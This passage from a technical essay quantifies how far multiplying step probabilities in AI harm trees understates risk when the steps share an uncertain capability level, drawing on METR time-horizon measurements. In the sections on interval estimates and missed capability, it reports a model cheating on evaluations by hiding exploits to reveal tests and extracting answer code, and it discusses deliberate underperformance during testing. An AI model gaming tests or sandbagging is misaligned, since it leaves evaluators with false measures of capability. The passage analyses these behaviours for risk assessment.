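The lognormal formula is unreliable once (n − ½)σ² exceeds ln(1/m), where m is the mean of p and σ² is the variance of ln p, because more than half of the average of pⁿ then comes from impossible values of p above 1. Nuclear engineers seldom get near this limit. A lognormal with the same mean (0.0015) and variance as the failure probability of the NRC's valves would not cross it with fewer than eight valves. Steps in an AI harm tree are often much more likely than a valve failure. With a mean of 0.1 and an error factor of 5, three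 steps are enough to cross the limit.

Even in Collier and Reistle's two-event example, about 0.2% of the distribution lies above 1, the maximum possible probability, and that part supplies 19% of the average of p². Removing it lowers the AND gate's probability from 0.026 to 0.021.

Cutting off the impossible values creates a different problem because it lowers the mean. Collier and Reistle show this with a lognormal that has a mean of 0.5 and an error factor of 5. About 12% of that distribution lies above 1. (Their paper gives 24%, which would be right if 0.5 were the median.) Removing this part lowers the mean to 0.33, so the analyst is no longer using the probability the expert gave. Collier and Reistle advise against modelling probabilities with any distribution that needs frequent truncation.

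The gamma also has no upper limit, but its tail thins out much faster. In the comparison above, values over 1 contribute less than a ten-thousandth of its average of p³. The beta has no values over 1, so it is the safer default for steps that are not rare.

### How wide the distribution has to be

Solving the formulas for the coefficient of variation shows that, for two steps, the error R reaches 10 when this coefficient is 3 and 100 when it is about 10, whatever the shape of the distribution.

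| Shape | R = 10, three steps | R = 10, five steps | R = 100, three steps | R = 100, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point (0 or h) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gamma | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Lognormal | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The beta again falls between the two-point shape and the gamma. The lognormal row assumes that p is usually small. At a mean of 0.001, impossible values (p above 1) account for less than 1% of each R in that row.

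The width needed for a tenfold error depends more on the number of steps than on the shape of the distribution. Going from two steps to five cuts that width by a factor of three to six, while changing the shape at five steps changes it by less than a factor of two. The shape matters more to an analyst who already knows the width and wants the size of the error, which ranged from 50 to 357 depending on the shape.

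Deng writes that in nuclear risk assessment the standard deviation is usually several times the mean, which would be enough to cause a large error with only two events. That seems too strong as a general rule, since in Deng's own examples the standard deviation is 1.4 times the mean for the pump and 0.7 times the mean for the generator. But even a ratio of 0.7 would produce a tenfold error in a chain of five steps with gamma-distributed probabilities.

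If each step's probability has a lognormal distribution and all the steps depend on the same unknown, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk tenfold when the error factor (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) is 12 with two steps, 4.2 with three and 2.2 with five. A hundredfold error needs an error factor of 7.7 with three steps and 3.1 with five. Most people would regard a 95th percentile a little over twice the median as a fairly confident estimate, yet with five steps that much uncertainty produces a tenfold error.

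## How uncertain is AI capability, and how sharply do the steps depend on it?

The distribution of p depends on how capable the model might be and how quickly a step goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain as capability rises. Few analysts have a direct opinion about the distribution, but they are more likely to have opinions about these two inputs. Multiplying the steps' probabilities causes little error if they barely change across the range of possible capability levels, even when that range is wide, but it can cause a large error over a narrow range if every step switches from failure to success somewhere inside it.

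### The normal-curve model

Suppose the analyst's uncertainty about θ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that a step of difficulty d succeeds with probability:

p(θ) = Φ((θ − d)/s)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The step has a 50% chance of happening when θ equals d, and a larger s makes the rise more gradual. As θ goes from d − s to d + s, p rises from 0.16 to 0.84.

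There is another way to picture the same model. Each step succeeds if capability plus luck exceeds the difficulty, where luck is normal with standard deviation s and every step gets its own draw. Two steps share θ but not luck. The sum of capability and luck has variance τ² + s², of which τ² is common to both steps, so the two sums have correlation:

ρ = τ²/(s² + τ²)

The marginal probability of a step is Φ((μ − d)/√(s² + τ²)). When the marginals are fixed, R depends only on ρ, which depends only on the ratio of τ to s.

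If τ is much larger than s, the step is probably either very likely or very unlikely at the model's true capability, and the analyst doesn't know which. With a marginal probability of 0.5 and τ ten times s, p is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in about 90% of cases. With τ a tenth of s, p is between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases, and multiplying causes little error. The table shows R for steps with a marginal probability of 0.1.

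| τ relative to s | ρ | R, two steps | R, three steps | R, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 47 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 3.2 | 16 | about 600 |
| Double | 0.8 | 5.6 | 41 | about 2,800 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Banks use this construction for loans and usually call it the one-factor or Vasicek model. A borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold, and that value depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. The economy takes the place of capability, and ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' asset values. Doria and colleagues note that threshold models of this kind are equivalent to mixture models whenever defaults are independent given the common factors, so one can use whichever is more convenient.

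### Equal shares of capability and luck

At ρ = 0.5, τ equals s. Two steps that each have a marginal probability of 0.1 then both succeed with probability 0.032, compared with 0.01 from multiplying, so R is 3.2. If each marginal probability is 0.01, both steps succeed with probability 0.00129, compared with 0.0001 from multiplying, so R is 12.9.

When the marginal is 0.5, p is uniform, meaning the analyst considers every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that n steps all succeed is then exactly 1/(n + 1). If capability is measured from its mean in units of τ, a step fails only when its bad luck exceeds capability. Capability and the bad luck of the n steps are n + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve. All n steps succeed when capability is the largest draw, and each draw is equally likely to be the largest. For five steps, the probability is 1/6, while multiplying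 gives 1/32, so R is 5.3. For ten steps, R is 93.

ρ is the correlation between the steps' hidden sums of capability and luck. The correlation between their outcomes is lower and depends on how likely the steps are. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.33 for steps with a marginal probability of 0.5, 0.25 at 0.1 and 0.12 at 0.01. Even with an outcome correlation of only 0.12, the probability that two steps both happen is 12.9 times the product of their probabilities (R = 12.9).

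### What the tails of the capability distribution do

A normal distribution for θ is convenient but may be a poor choice for long routes. Suppose there are five steps, each with a marginal probability of 0.1, and ρ = 0.05, which makes τ a little under a quarter of s. The probability that all five succeed is 0.000038, and R is only 3.8.

Suppose we replace the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the same median and 95% interval. Each step's marginal probability is still 0.10 to two decimal places, but R is now about 38. Two analysts could therefore report the same best guess, interval and step probabilities, yet differ tenfold on the probability of harm.

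The normal and heavier-tailed distributions give very different probabilities for very high capability. The model would have to be 5.7τ more capable than the best guess for each step to have an even chance. The probability of that is about 1 in 200 million under the normal distribution and about 1 in 760 under the heavier-tailed one. Ordinary forecasting errors don't provide enough evidence to tell which distribution is right.

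A small chance of a large mistake has an even stronger effect. We can keep the normal distribution but add a 1% chance that testing missed a large capability, in which case each step succeeds with probability 0.9. Each step's marginal probability rises only from 0.100 to 0.108, but the probability that all five succeed rises from 0.000038 to 0.0059, and R is about 400.

| Steps | Joint probability without the 1% chance | With it | Share supplied by the 1% chance |
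|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0116 | 0.0196 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.000038 | 0.0059 | 99% |

The missed-capability case contributes 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or 0.0059, to the joint probability. Its factor of 0.01 applies only once, while the ordinary case has a factor of roughly 0.1 at each of the five steps. A 1 in 16,000 chance of missed capability would be enough for that case to supply half of the joint probability. At 1%, the analyst's opinion about ordinary capability levels has almost no bearing on the final figure.

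The exact shape of the distribution matters less to lenders. Doria and colleagues use a beta distribution for the default probability, citing a textbook finding that, once the mean and variance are fixed, the shape matters mainly beyond the 99th percentile of the number of defaults. An analyst estimating the chance that five unlikely steps all succeed is already working beyond that percentile.

### Estimating s from time horizons

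The best public data for estimating τ and s come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times mostly come from paid experts who attempted the same tasks.

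In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is almost the normal-curve model under other names, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. (A logistic curve and a normal curve have nearly the same shape.) METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five. A normal curve reaches 0.8 at 0.84s above its midpoint, so:

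s = ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)/0.84

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports the two horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. That gives an s of 2.0, which is a factor of about seven because s is in natural logarithms. If GPT-5 does a task of some length half the time, it does a task seven times as long about one time in six.

Steepness is hard to estimate for a single model. METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by how well each predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The version that predicted best gave every model the same steepness. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that version puts the horizons at 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes after a correction for noise in the task lengths, so s is again 2.0. Fitting a separate steepness for Opus 4.6 gives an s of about 2.8.

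The higher figure is probably an artefact. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, which lowers s to about 1.8. The success rate of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell even more abruptly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it solved nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four, although the drop could be partly chance because there were only 14 tasks in that range.

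A value of 2.0 therefore seems reasonable for a step if the analyst knows only how long it would take a person. It would be too high for a step that the analyst knows better. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* stresses that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

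If luck decided each attempt, nearly all of those tasks would have mixed results. With six or eight attempts per task, the split into thirds implies that differences in difficulty are about three times as large as the luck, so luck accounts for about a tenth of s². An analyst who knew exactly how hard each step was for AI models, for instance from tests of earlier models, would use an s of about 0.6. Better knowledge of the steps therefore makes multiplying their probabilities less accurate, because the remaining uncertainty is mostly shared by the steps.

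### Estimating τ from confidence intervals

τ is the difference between the logarithms of the two ends of a 95% interval, divided by 3.92, because a normal distribution has 95% of its weight within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The result is on the same scale as s.

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. In late 2025, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. A few months later, the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a nearly saturated benchmark, which has few very long tasks and often only rough guesses of how long they take humans.

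OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated. In June, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code containing the answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

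| Model and scoring | 50% horizon | Interval | τ | ρ if s is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.73 | 0.43 |

So ρ is probably below 0.1 for a model tested on tasks like the steps in question, as long as the steps' difficulties are uncertain. With Opus 4.6's value of 0.09 and steps that each have a probability of 0.1, R is 1.3 for two steps and 9 for five. If the analyst knew the difficulties and used an s of 0.6, ρ would be about 0.5 for the same interval.

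Newer models have moved further up the scale. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new suite of tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

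Longer tasks should improve the estimates above, which relied on extrapolation for the value of s at the difficult end, where the steps of a serious harm are likely to be. In the normal-curve model for Opus 4.6, a step with probability 0.1 corresponds to a task about fifteen times longer than the horizon, or roughly 180 hours. The older suite had no task over 30 hours, and METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

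Equal steps on the log-time scale may also not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in the logarithm of time elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Relabelling the capability levels doesn't change R, because it changes neither p at each level nor the chance of that level. But treating uncertainty as a bell curve in log time is a choice, and the same bell curve on another scale would describe a different opinion.

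### Uncertainty that the intervals leave out

The intervals treat the human time for each task as known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty about those times, which widened the horizon intervals by 14%. An error that affected all the times in the same direction would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people, it would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Treating that factor as one standard deviation raises ρ for Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to 0.22.

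Errors in individual task lengths are also large. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. Much of this error averages out over many tasks. If an analyst misjudges the difficulty of every step in the same direction, the error acts exactly like uncertainty about capability and belongs in τ, whereas misjudging a single step adds to that step's luck and belongs in s.

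The largest omission is how well results on METR's tasks predict success at the steps of a real attack. METR found that horizons in other domains grew at similar rates but differed in absolute length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for internal work. The projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

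Naam's figures are evidence of a bias, and a known bias doesn't raise τ. If every benchmark horizon were exactly 33 times too long for real work, an analyst could divide by 33 and be as certain as before. But nobody knows the right factor for deceiving employees or deploying malicious code, and the same factor may apply to several steps at once. The table adds this uncertainty to the measured interval for Opus 4.6, with s at 2.0 and a marginal probability of 0.1 for each step.

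| Uncertainty about capability | τ | ρ | R, two steps | R, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured interval only | 0.64 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 9 |
| Transfer uncertain by up to 10 times either way | 1.3 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 150 |
| Transfer uncertain by up to 100 times either way | 2.4 | 0.60 | 3.9 | about 1,000 |

In the table, "up to" means a 95% range. The second row seems the most defensible for a route through an ordinary company network, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. For ρ to be 0.5, the analyst's estimate of the horizon would have to be uncertain by a factor of 50 in either direction. That is too much uncertainty for a model with good test results on closely related tasks, but perhaps not for steps that nobody has tested.

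In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. If the distribution were lognormal, the standard deviation of the horizon's natural log would be about 0.6, only about as large as the measurement uncertainty for Opus 4.6. But by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, so the range was probably too narrow.

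### How much of capability is general

So far every step has depended on the same capability, θ. If skill at writing malicious code were independent of skill at deceiving people, multiplying the probabilities of a coding step and a deception step would not understate the chance that both succeed.

Benchmark scores suggest that a single number captures much of the difference between models but misses differences that matter at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one overall index and computes separate versions for particular domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 is behind overall, at 164, but ahead in software engineering, at 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two domain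 scores is larger than the 2-point gap between the models' overall scores.

A high score on the index does not guarantee good results on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. Models' judgment also lags behind their coding. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

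The model can account for this by splitting τ² into a general part and a part specific to each domain. Two steps in the same domain share both parts, while steps in different domains share only the general one. Suppose τ equals s and half of τ² is general. Then ρ is still 0.5 within a domain but 0.25 between domains. For two steps that each have a marginal probability of 0.1, R is 3.2 if they are in the same domain and 1.9 if they are not. Multiplying therefore understates the risk more for a route made up entirely of hacking steps than for one that alternates between hacking and persuasion.

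The size of τ depends on how much of an analyst's remaining uncertainty about a model is common to the steps. A strong general factor among existing models would not settle this either, because it describes how models differ from each other. Even if the factor were strong, an analyst who knew a model's general score precisely would have little general uncertainty left.

### Capability that testing misses

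The missed-capability example above used a 1% chance without justifying it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the clearest sign that the calculation should include such a chance. Changing only how cheating was scored raised the model's horizon from 11.3 hours to over 270, a factor of at least 24. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a task as instructed, but less so for assessing an attack, where the attacker may need the ability to find an exploit that reveals hidden information.

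METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Using this outside evidence is sensible, and it makes the 270-hour figure unlikely to describe ordinary software work. But the chance of a surprise is still higher than the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours implies.

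Tests before release are also short. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to test capability. A model can look weaker than it is if evaluators choose poor software for its tool use or give it too little computing budget to finish. METR tries to limit this by first adjusting its setup on a separate set of tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found another source of underestimation, since accounting for the people who failed at tasks raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

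A model could also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so. That is reassuring for most purposes, but for a five-step route, an analyst could ignore the possibility only if its probability were below about 1 in 16,000, and no evaluation of this kind supports a figure that low.

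On average, tests may well overstate what a model can do in practice. When METR counted only private tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and most of the alternative fits also lowered the horizons of recent models. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Allowing for this lowers the marginal probability of each step, but very high capability remains possible, and most of the joint probability comes from those high-capability cases.

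### One uncertain model, or many different attackers

So far, τ has described an analyst's uncertainty about one model. Capability also varies between attackers, because some use better models and some are more skilled. If capability has the same distribution across attackers as in the analyst's beliefs, the average probability that all the steps succeed is the same, but the pattern of outcomes is very different.

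If an attack has five steps, each with a marginal probability of 0.1, and ρ = 0.5, the complete attack succeeds with probability 0.006, or an average of 6 successes in 1,000 attacks.

| | All attackers share one uncertain capability level | Each attacker has a separate level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successful attacks | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one success | 15% | 99.7% |
| Average number of successes if there are any | 40 | 6 |

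In the shared case, the most likely outcome is that no attacks succeed, but there is a 15% chance that many do. With separate levels, it is almost certain that a few attacks succeed. An insurer could spread the risk over many customers when levels are separate, but in the shared case the losses would hit all of them together.

Real attacks combine the two. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of model matters. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Attackers' capabilities also differ because their models were released at different times. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. For attackers whose models are spread evenly over a year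 of releases, the logarithm of the horizon then has a standard deviation of about 0.66, which is as large as the measurement uncertainty for Opus 4.6.

To calculate the average probability that a single attack succeeds, the analyst can add the two variances if they are independent. Uncertainty as large as that for Opus 4.6, combined with the spread in capability among a year's models, gives a τ of about 0.92 and, with s at 2.0, a ρ of 0.17. To predict how many attacks will succeed, the analyst has to keep the two variances separate.

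Data can also reduce these uncertainties to different degrees. Researchers could estimate how much attackers vary from records of many attacks by different groups, because groups that complete the early steps would complete the later ones unusually often. They could estimate the capability level shared by attackers using the same model only after attacks with that model had begun, and a new model with an unknown level would make it uncertain again.

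## Which tree structures enlarge the error, and which shrink or reverse it?

Nearly every R so far was for a single route whose steps all get easier as capability rises. A full harm tree also has alternative routes, retries, safeguards and steps that have little to do with AI, and these can change both the size and the direction of the error. In the two-state example, the model is capable with probability 0.1 and every step has a marginal probability of 0.1. Assuming independence understates by a factor of about 5,900 the chance that five steps all succeed, but overstates by a factor of two the chance that at least one of three succeeds.

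For trees with gates other than AND, R here means the true probability of the top event divided by the probability an analyst gets by treating the steps as independent.

### Chains of AND gates

In an AND chain, only the steps that depend on capability affect R, because the constant probabilities of the other steps cancel. Suppose three of an attack's five steps, such as renting a server or finding someone to collect the money, are no easier with a better model. In the two-state example, R for the whole attack is then 8.1, the same as for the two capability-dependent steps alone.

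Steps can also depend on separate unknowns. For example, three steps might depend on the model's capability and two on how well the company defends itself. If the analyst considers these unknowns independent, R for the attack is the R of the first group times the R of the second. With the two-state numbers for both unknowns, R is 73 × 8.1, or about 590. That error is still large, but it is a tenth of the error for five steps that all share one unknown.

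Layers of safeguards also form an AND chain, because harm occurs only if every layer fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 1 in 10. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated, the same as for a single technique.

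Even a weak correlation makes it much more likely that every safeguard fails than if failures were independent. With the beta distribution that gave a correlation of 0.09 between outcomes, all ten safeguards fail with probability 1 in 92,378, about 100,000 times the probability under independence. With the two-state numbers, they all fail with probability 0.035, even though each one still has a 10% chance of holding in the bad state.

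Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. One such condition is an extreme or sudden jump in AI capability, which could defeat methods that worked up to a certain level. This is close to a shared θ. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate a correlation, so it can't show where the real figure lies between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10.

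Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often choose a technique whose failures are less correlated with the others, even if it has a higher failure rate. The two-state numbers support this. The probability that all nine safeguards fail together is 0.039. Adding a tenth of the same kind lowers it only to 0.035, while instead adding one that fails half the time, independently of the others, lowers it to 0.019.

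### OR gates

Under an OR gate, assuming independence usually overstates the risk instead of understating it. The gate's output fails to occur only if every input fails. Because each input's probability of failure decreases as capability rises, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the chance of every input failing is at least as high as independence implies. The chance that at least one input succeeds is therefore no higher than independence implies.

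With two steps, the probability that both succeed and the probability that at least one does always add up to the sum of the steps' individual probabilities. Any dependence that raises one therefore lowers the other by the same amount. In the two-state example, dependence raises the probability that both succeed (the AND gate) from 0.01 to 0.081 and lowers the probability that at least one does (the OR gate) from 0.19 to 0.119. Both change by 0.071, but assuming independence understates the AND gate's probability eightfold and overstates the OR gate's less than twofold.

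The error at an OR gate also has a much lower limit than the error at an AND gate. The probability that at least one input succeeds can't be lower than the probability of the likeliest input, and the figure calculated by assuming independence can't exceed the sum of the inputs' probabilities. With n inputs, assuming independence can therefore overstate the answer by at most a factor of n. For ten inputs with probability 0.1 each, the limit is a factor of 6.5, whereas at an AND gate with the same inputs, assuming independence can understate the answer by a factor of up to a billion.

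Some harms require a certain number of steps from a larger set, such as any two of three possible security failures. For this kind of gate, R lies between its values for AND and OR gates.

| Successes needed out of three steps | Assuming independence | True probability in the two-state example | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.271 | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| At least two | 0.028 | 0.098 | 3.5 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.073 | 73 |

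### Evidence from intrusion detection

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured dependence between the stages of an AI system that detects network attacks. A language model first sorts traffic into one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, then classifies the attack as one of four variants. Li calibrated each stage to output a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, and counted an error when the set missed it. The experiment used six open models and two collections of recorded traffic.

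The correlation between errors at the two stages averaged 0.30. Li calculates that if each stage made an error 5% of the time, the chance of any error would be 8.3%, about 15% lower than the 9.75% expected under independence. The chance of errors at both stages would be 1.67% instead of 0.25%, or 6.7 times as high. Li derived these figures from the measured correlation and did not test a system in which both stages have to fail.

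The correlation differed widely between the two collections. It was about 0.01 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.58 for probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. In the same calculation, these correlations raise the chance of a double error by a factor of 1.2 for denial-of-service attacks and 12 for probes, so the 6.7 based on the average correlation is not accurate for either task Li measured.

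To find the source of the dependence, Li had different models handle the two stages on the same traffic. For the probes, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model did both stages or two models did one each. It dropped to about 0.01 when Li shuffled the traffic so that the two stages received different cases. Using the same model for both stages added no measurable dependence, and the dependence came from cases that were hard for every model.

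This result counts against the idea that a defender can make errors independent by buying the second stage from another company. It also doesn't support, at least for this task, Ghanem's hypothesis that sharing a model family makes failures more dependent. Ghanem could still be right about shared training data, because Li fine-tuned all six models on the same labelled traffic, and gaps in it might make the same cases hard for all of them. For a harm tree, the result suggests that an attacker who uses a different model for each step may not make the steps independent, because a badly defended company may be easy for all of the models to attack.

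Li's first attempt at the experiment gave a correlation of 0.78, but this was an artefact. The second label was just another name for the first, so a case that went wrong at one stage nearly always went wrong at the other. An analyst can make the same mistake in a harm tree by listing one event as two steps. The second step is then certain once the first has happened, so multiplying by its marginal probability of, say, 0.1 understates the risk tenfold.

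Correlations between pairs of steps don't determine the risk of a longer chain. Li proves this with three events that each have probability 0.5, where any two occur together with probability 0.27. The probability that all three occur can then be 0.04 or 0.27, depending on the joint distribution. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.125, so R is 0.32 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, even though every pair is positively correlated in both.

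This range narrows considerably if all three steps depend on a shared capability level θ through the same curve p(θ) and are independent given θ. With the same marginal and pairwise probabilities, the probability that all three steps occur is then between 0.146 and 0.164, and R is between 1.17 and 1.31. The pairwise data are therefore much more useful to an analyst who can defend the claim that one common factor explains them.

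### Alternative routes to the same harm

Most harm trees combine AND and OR gates. The extortion tree, for example, has an OR gate for its two ways of gaining access. With the two-state numbers on all four basic events, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.0019. The true probability is 0.080, so R is 42, compared with 73 if there were only one way of gaining access.

Adding more alternative routes to the harm shrinks the error further. Suppose there are ten three-step routes that share no steps but all depend on the same AI model. The product method multiplies the marginal probabilities along each route, then combines the routes as if they were independent.

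| Number of three-step routes | Product method | True probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.093 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.101 | 0.16 |

A capable model completes any one route with probability 0.729, so with ten routes it is almost certain to complete at least one. An incapable model almost never completes any. The true probability therefore levels off near 0.1, the probability that the model is capable. The product method adds about 0.001 for each new route, so its estimate overtakes the true probability at around 105 routes and is far too high at 1,000. The estimate is nearly exact at 100 routes only because the errors at the two kinds of gate happen to cancel.

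How quickly the error shrinks as routes are added depends on how reliably a capable model completes each route. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.5 if the model is capable and 0 if it isn't. R is then 100 for one route and still 59 for ten, because a capable model has a 26% chance of failing on all ten. An analyst can't assume that a long list of routes cancels most of the error without knowing how likely a capable model is to complete each one.

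The gates can also come in the other order, with OR gates feeding an AND gate. Suppose an attack has three stages and the attacker has three ways of completing each. Treating everything as independent gives each stage a probability of 0.271 and the attack a probability of 0.020. The true probability of the attack is 0.100, so the estimate is five times too low. If the analyst lowers each stage to its correct probability of 0.130 but still multiplies the three stages, the estimate drops to 0.0022, which is 46 times too low. Correcting only the OR gates makes the estimate worse because their error was offsetting part of the error at the AND gate.

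Engineers have found errors in the same direction in mixed trees outside AI. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) revisits a standard fault tree for a pressure tank and describes an earlier study of it. That study dropped the assumption that the components were independent, replaced single probabilities with intervals, and found that the original analysis had underestimated the chance of failure.

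### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Repeated attempts work like inputs to an OR gate, and they share one θ if the attacker keeps using the same model. The table of routes therefore also applies to ten or a hundred attempts at a single route, provided the attempts are independent once θ is fixed. Retrying makes success nearly certain with a capable model but helps little with an incapable one.

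An analyst might correctly calculate a 7.3% chance that one attempt succeeds, but then wrongly treat ten attempts as independent. This gives a 53% chance of at least one success, when the true chance is 10%. The expected number of successes, 0.73, is correct either way. That number may be all the analyst needs for a harm that adds up with every success, such as money stolen, but it is a poor guide to a harm that needs to happen only once.

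With a smoother distribution, the chance of at least one success keeps rising with more attempts, but slowly. For a task whose success probability p follows the looser of the two beta distributions described earlier (mean 0.1, a + b = 1), that chance is 0.26 after 10 attempts, 0.41 after 100 and 0.53 after 1,000. If the attempts were independent, it would be 0.65 after 10 and nearly 1 after 100.

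Language models show this pattern when they make many attempts at a set of problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The failure rate on each problem fitted this formula, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b, because a few very hard problems made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

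Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the slow decline depends on how much of the distribution of p lies close to zero. For a beta distribution, the exponent b equals the parameter a, which is 0.1 in the example above. Once the number of attempts is large, making ten times as many therefore removes only about a fifth of the remaining chance of failure.

Other researchers use the same statistical model to make predictions. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it to predict the success rate with more attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also treats repeated answers to a question as independent given one hidden success probability. In these studies p varies between problems, while in a harm tree the distribution of p describes the analyst's uncertainty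 about one AI model. The calculation is the same, but the analyst has no set of solved and unsolved problems from which to estimate the distribution.

### Safeguards that improve with capability

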